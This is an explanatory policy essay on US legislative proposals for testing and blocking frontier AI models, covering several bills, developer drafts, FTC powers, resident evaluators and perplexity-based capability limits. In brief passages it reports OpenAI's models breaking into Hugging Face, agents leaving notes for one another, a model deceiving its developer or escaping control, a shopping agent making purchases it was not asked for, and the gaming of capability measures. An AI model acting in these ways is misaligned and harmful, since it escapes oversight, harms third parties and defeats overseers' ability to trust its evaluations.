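On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress its own legislative proposals, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trump had asked two of his advisers for them in an order of December 11, 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

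The White House's national policy framework for AI is not binding. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) lists the framework's priorities as child safety, community protections, free speech, innovation, workforce readiness and federal preemption of certain state AI laws. In the framework, the White House also warns Congress against vague standards and open-ended liability. Pre-release review is not among these priorities, perhaps because the White House published the framework shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos. The framework therefore gives Congress little guidance on who should test a frontier model, who could stop its release or how a developer could appeal.

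### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research group, says he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who was worried about Mythos's hacking ability. In June they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits, according to Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

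On July 23 they introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties (*Congress moves at tech pace*). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write rules, several of them due within 180 days, and license private auditors called independent verification organisations. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines these to include the theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

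The duties increase with the size of the developer. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also need an outsider to certify that they followed their chosen safety framework, and only the very largest would need a licensed auditor to judge whether their safety practices were good enough. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, highlighted an emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

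Other House members proposed narrower bills that summer. One, introduced on June 25, would make developers report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Another, proposed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

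### The December bills

In early December, members of Congress put forward two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them with a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act was considered the strongest of the proposals. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, wrote it. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and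 to keep people involved in AI development.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would set up full licensing, so that no advanced model could be released without approval. Private verification organisations would do the testing under both this bill and the FRONTIER Act.

The bills differ less on appeals than in other respects. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a company can normally ask a federal court to set aside an agency decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. This is the "ordinary court review" in the table, and it would apply unless Congress excluded it.

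| Proposal | Who tests | Who could stop a release | Appeal | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bills giving CAISI a legal basis | CAISI, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Nothing to appeal | Not enacted |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | Ordinary court review of penalties | Sent to committee in September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Private verification organisations | Commerce Department | At least ordinary court review | New text without Obernolte's formal support |
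| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Sponsors promise due process | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Commerce regulator, whose approval every advanced model needs | At least ordinary court review | Introduced December 3 |
| Senate leaders' talks | In dispute | The government, in some cases | Federal court | No public text |
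| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | A judge, at Commerce's request | The court rules before any block | Under revision |

The Senate talks could matter most because they include John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They are negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Klobuchar wants any deal to require developers to work with government experts on testing. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published her own principles on October 7, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

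The negotiators may find state law harder to settle than testing. The White House wants one national rule, while the SAFE AI Act's sponsors want a minimum that states can exceed. In the November statement that Jacobs's office published with the bill's outline, Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said she wanted to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. A Democratic Congress in January may prefer that approach, but enacting it would require Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

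The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timing. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If developers kept to their early 2026 rate, they would release 36 models in that time.

### What the developers proposed

After the June shutdown of its models, Anthropic called for a law setting out a transparent process for blocking unsafe releases. In October Politico published details of a draft bill the company had been showing lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill,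 Politico Reports* (2026)).

Evaluators registered with Commerce would examine each developer periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The evaluators would report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, and Commerce would then have to persuade a judge to block the model.

This would give a developer far more protection than Anthropic had in June, when Lutnick needed only a letter to impose his order. The weakness that led to the order, at least as Anthropic described it, would have fallen far short of the draft's threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Mark Neely, a governance consultant, welcomed a test that courts could enforce but warned that companies tend to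 "set the bar where the proposer can clear it" (*Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

OpenAI's June blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before a model's release but would not let CAISI block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that such a requirement is only as effective as CAISI's staffing allows. With a small budget, the requirement would only delay releases. The institute also questioned the need for a new industry of private assessors, since there were only about five frontier developers and government testers might be faster and more independent.

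### Where the authority should sit

White House control allows a faster response in an emergency. Lutnick's order against Anthropic took one afternoon, and an agency that first had to publish a rule and wait for comments could not act that fast. The president's staff can also combine what the NSA knows about foreign hackers with what Treasury knows about banks, and can give a company one office to deal with. Cairncross defended this flexibility in August.

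In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein defended a modest version of this approach, the voluntary review that Trump had just postponed. They worried about improvised demands for access, and also that banks and utilities might hesitate to use new models that nobody had checked. But they thought stable policy would have to come from Congress, because Trump's position depended too much on whom he had last spoken to.

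The June shutdown supports the case for legislation. According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved, and the decision resulted from a "war of influence" among people close to the president. In an August 4 letter released by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that staff cuts and susceptibility to outside interests had made it hard to trust the administration with oversight at all.

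An agency working under a statute could build up a permanent technical staff, continue under the next president and publish its criteria, so developers would know what to prepare for. Just Security warned in June that without broader safety rules, Commerce might be left with only one-off private directives. A statute could also give companies a proper appeal. The 2018 export-control law exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Anthropic could not have used that Act to challenge Lutnick's letter.

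However, the White House would still have influence over the process under a statute. If the SAFE AI Act passed now, Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who signed the June letter, would hold the blocking power. Published standards and court review would make it harder for him to single out a company, but the president could still dismiss him at will.

In May, Trump, Sacks and Chilson raised objections to voluntary review concerning the US lead over China, the risk that review would gradually become licensing, and the number of new models. These objections apply more strongly to compulsory review. The tests are also weak evidence for blocking a product. In 2024, for example, they gave contradictory hacking scores for OpenAI's o1.

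Delaying releases would shrink the American lead in AI, but by a limited amount. CAISI estimated that lead at eight months in spring 2026, so a 30-day wait would use up about an eighth of it and a 90-day wait more than a third. The loss would not grow with each release, provided developers could train the next model while officials reviewed the last one.

The better objection is that the tests are weak. It applies especially to the MONITOR Act, which would make every advanced model wait for approval. It applies less to incident reports or an emergency power, because officials could act on what a model had already done. On present evidence, a bill that combined these two measures with published test methods would be easier to defend than general licensing. It would also keep much of the speed that White House officials value.

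### What the Federal Trade Commission can do now

The FTC can investigate AI companies under existing law. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation it had begun that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

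The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. For example, the FTC could bring a case against a developer that sold a shopping agent knowing it often bought things customers had not asked for, even if the developer had never promised that the agent was safe.

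If the FTC proved a violation, it could order the company to change its practices, and the company could appeal to a federal court. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC can also ask a court for an injunction against an imminent violation, but it would need evidence about that product. It has no general right to test a model before release. Its standard is also poorly suited to some of the most serious risks, because the victims of a biological attack may not be the developer's customers.

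### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI began a similar arrangement in the autumn, with evaluators from METR at both companies and from Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI. Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners.

These evaluators could give a regulator much better evidence than a 30-day test of a finished model. Two months before the Hugging Face attack, a resident evaluator could have asked about the notes OpenAI's agents were leaving for one another. Evaluators can also learn which tests the company has stopped trusting and why.

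The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' independence. Resident examiners at large banks work for the government, and the bank cannot negotiate what they may look at or remove passages from their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept a right to redact, and OpenAI's assessors also work within an agreed scope. Nothing published about either arrangement requires the evaluators to report a dangerous finding to Commerce.

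Congress could write such arrangements into law by making access compulsory, requiring evaluators to report serious risks directly to the regulator, and paying them through a fee the regulator collects from developers. NIST would still have to define what counts as serious. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, suggests that NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies publish a common hazard scale within six months. Each level would have its own safeguards, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

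### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

A law also needs a trigger, a measurable event after which a developer must do more. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

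To calculate perplexity, evaluators give the model a text and record the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product would be 1/64 and the perplexity would be 4. This means the model's average uncertainty would be the same as if four tokens were equally likely at each step. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

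A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over the compute thresholds in Biden's order and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill because a developer could not avoid it by training an equally good predictor with a tenth of the computing. Evaluators can also measure perplexity during training, before anyone has used the model.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

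Perplexity would therefore work better as an early warning than as the only test. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could set a perplexity level that would trigger a full evaluation. Resident evaluators could check that the developer had not trained on the test text or held down the score. They could also start an evaluation themselves if a model improved sharply at hacking while its perplexity stayed the same.
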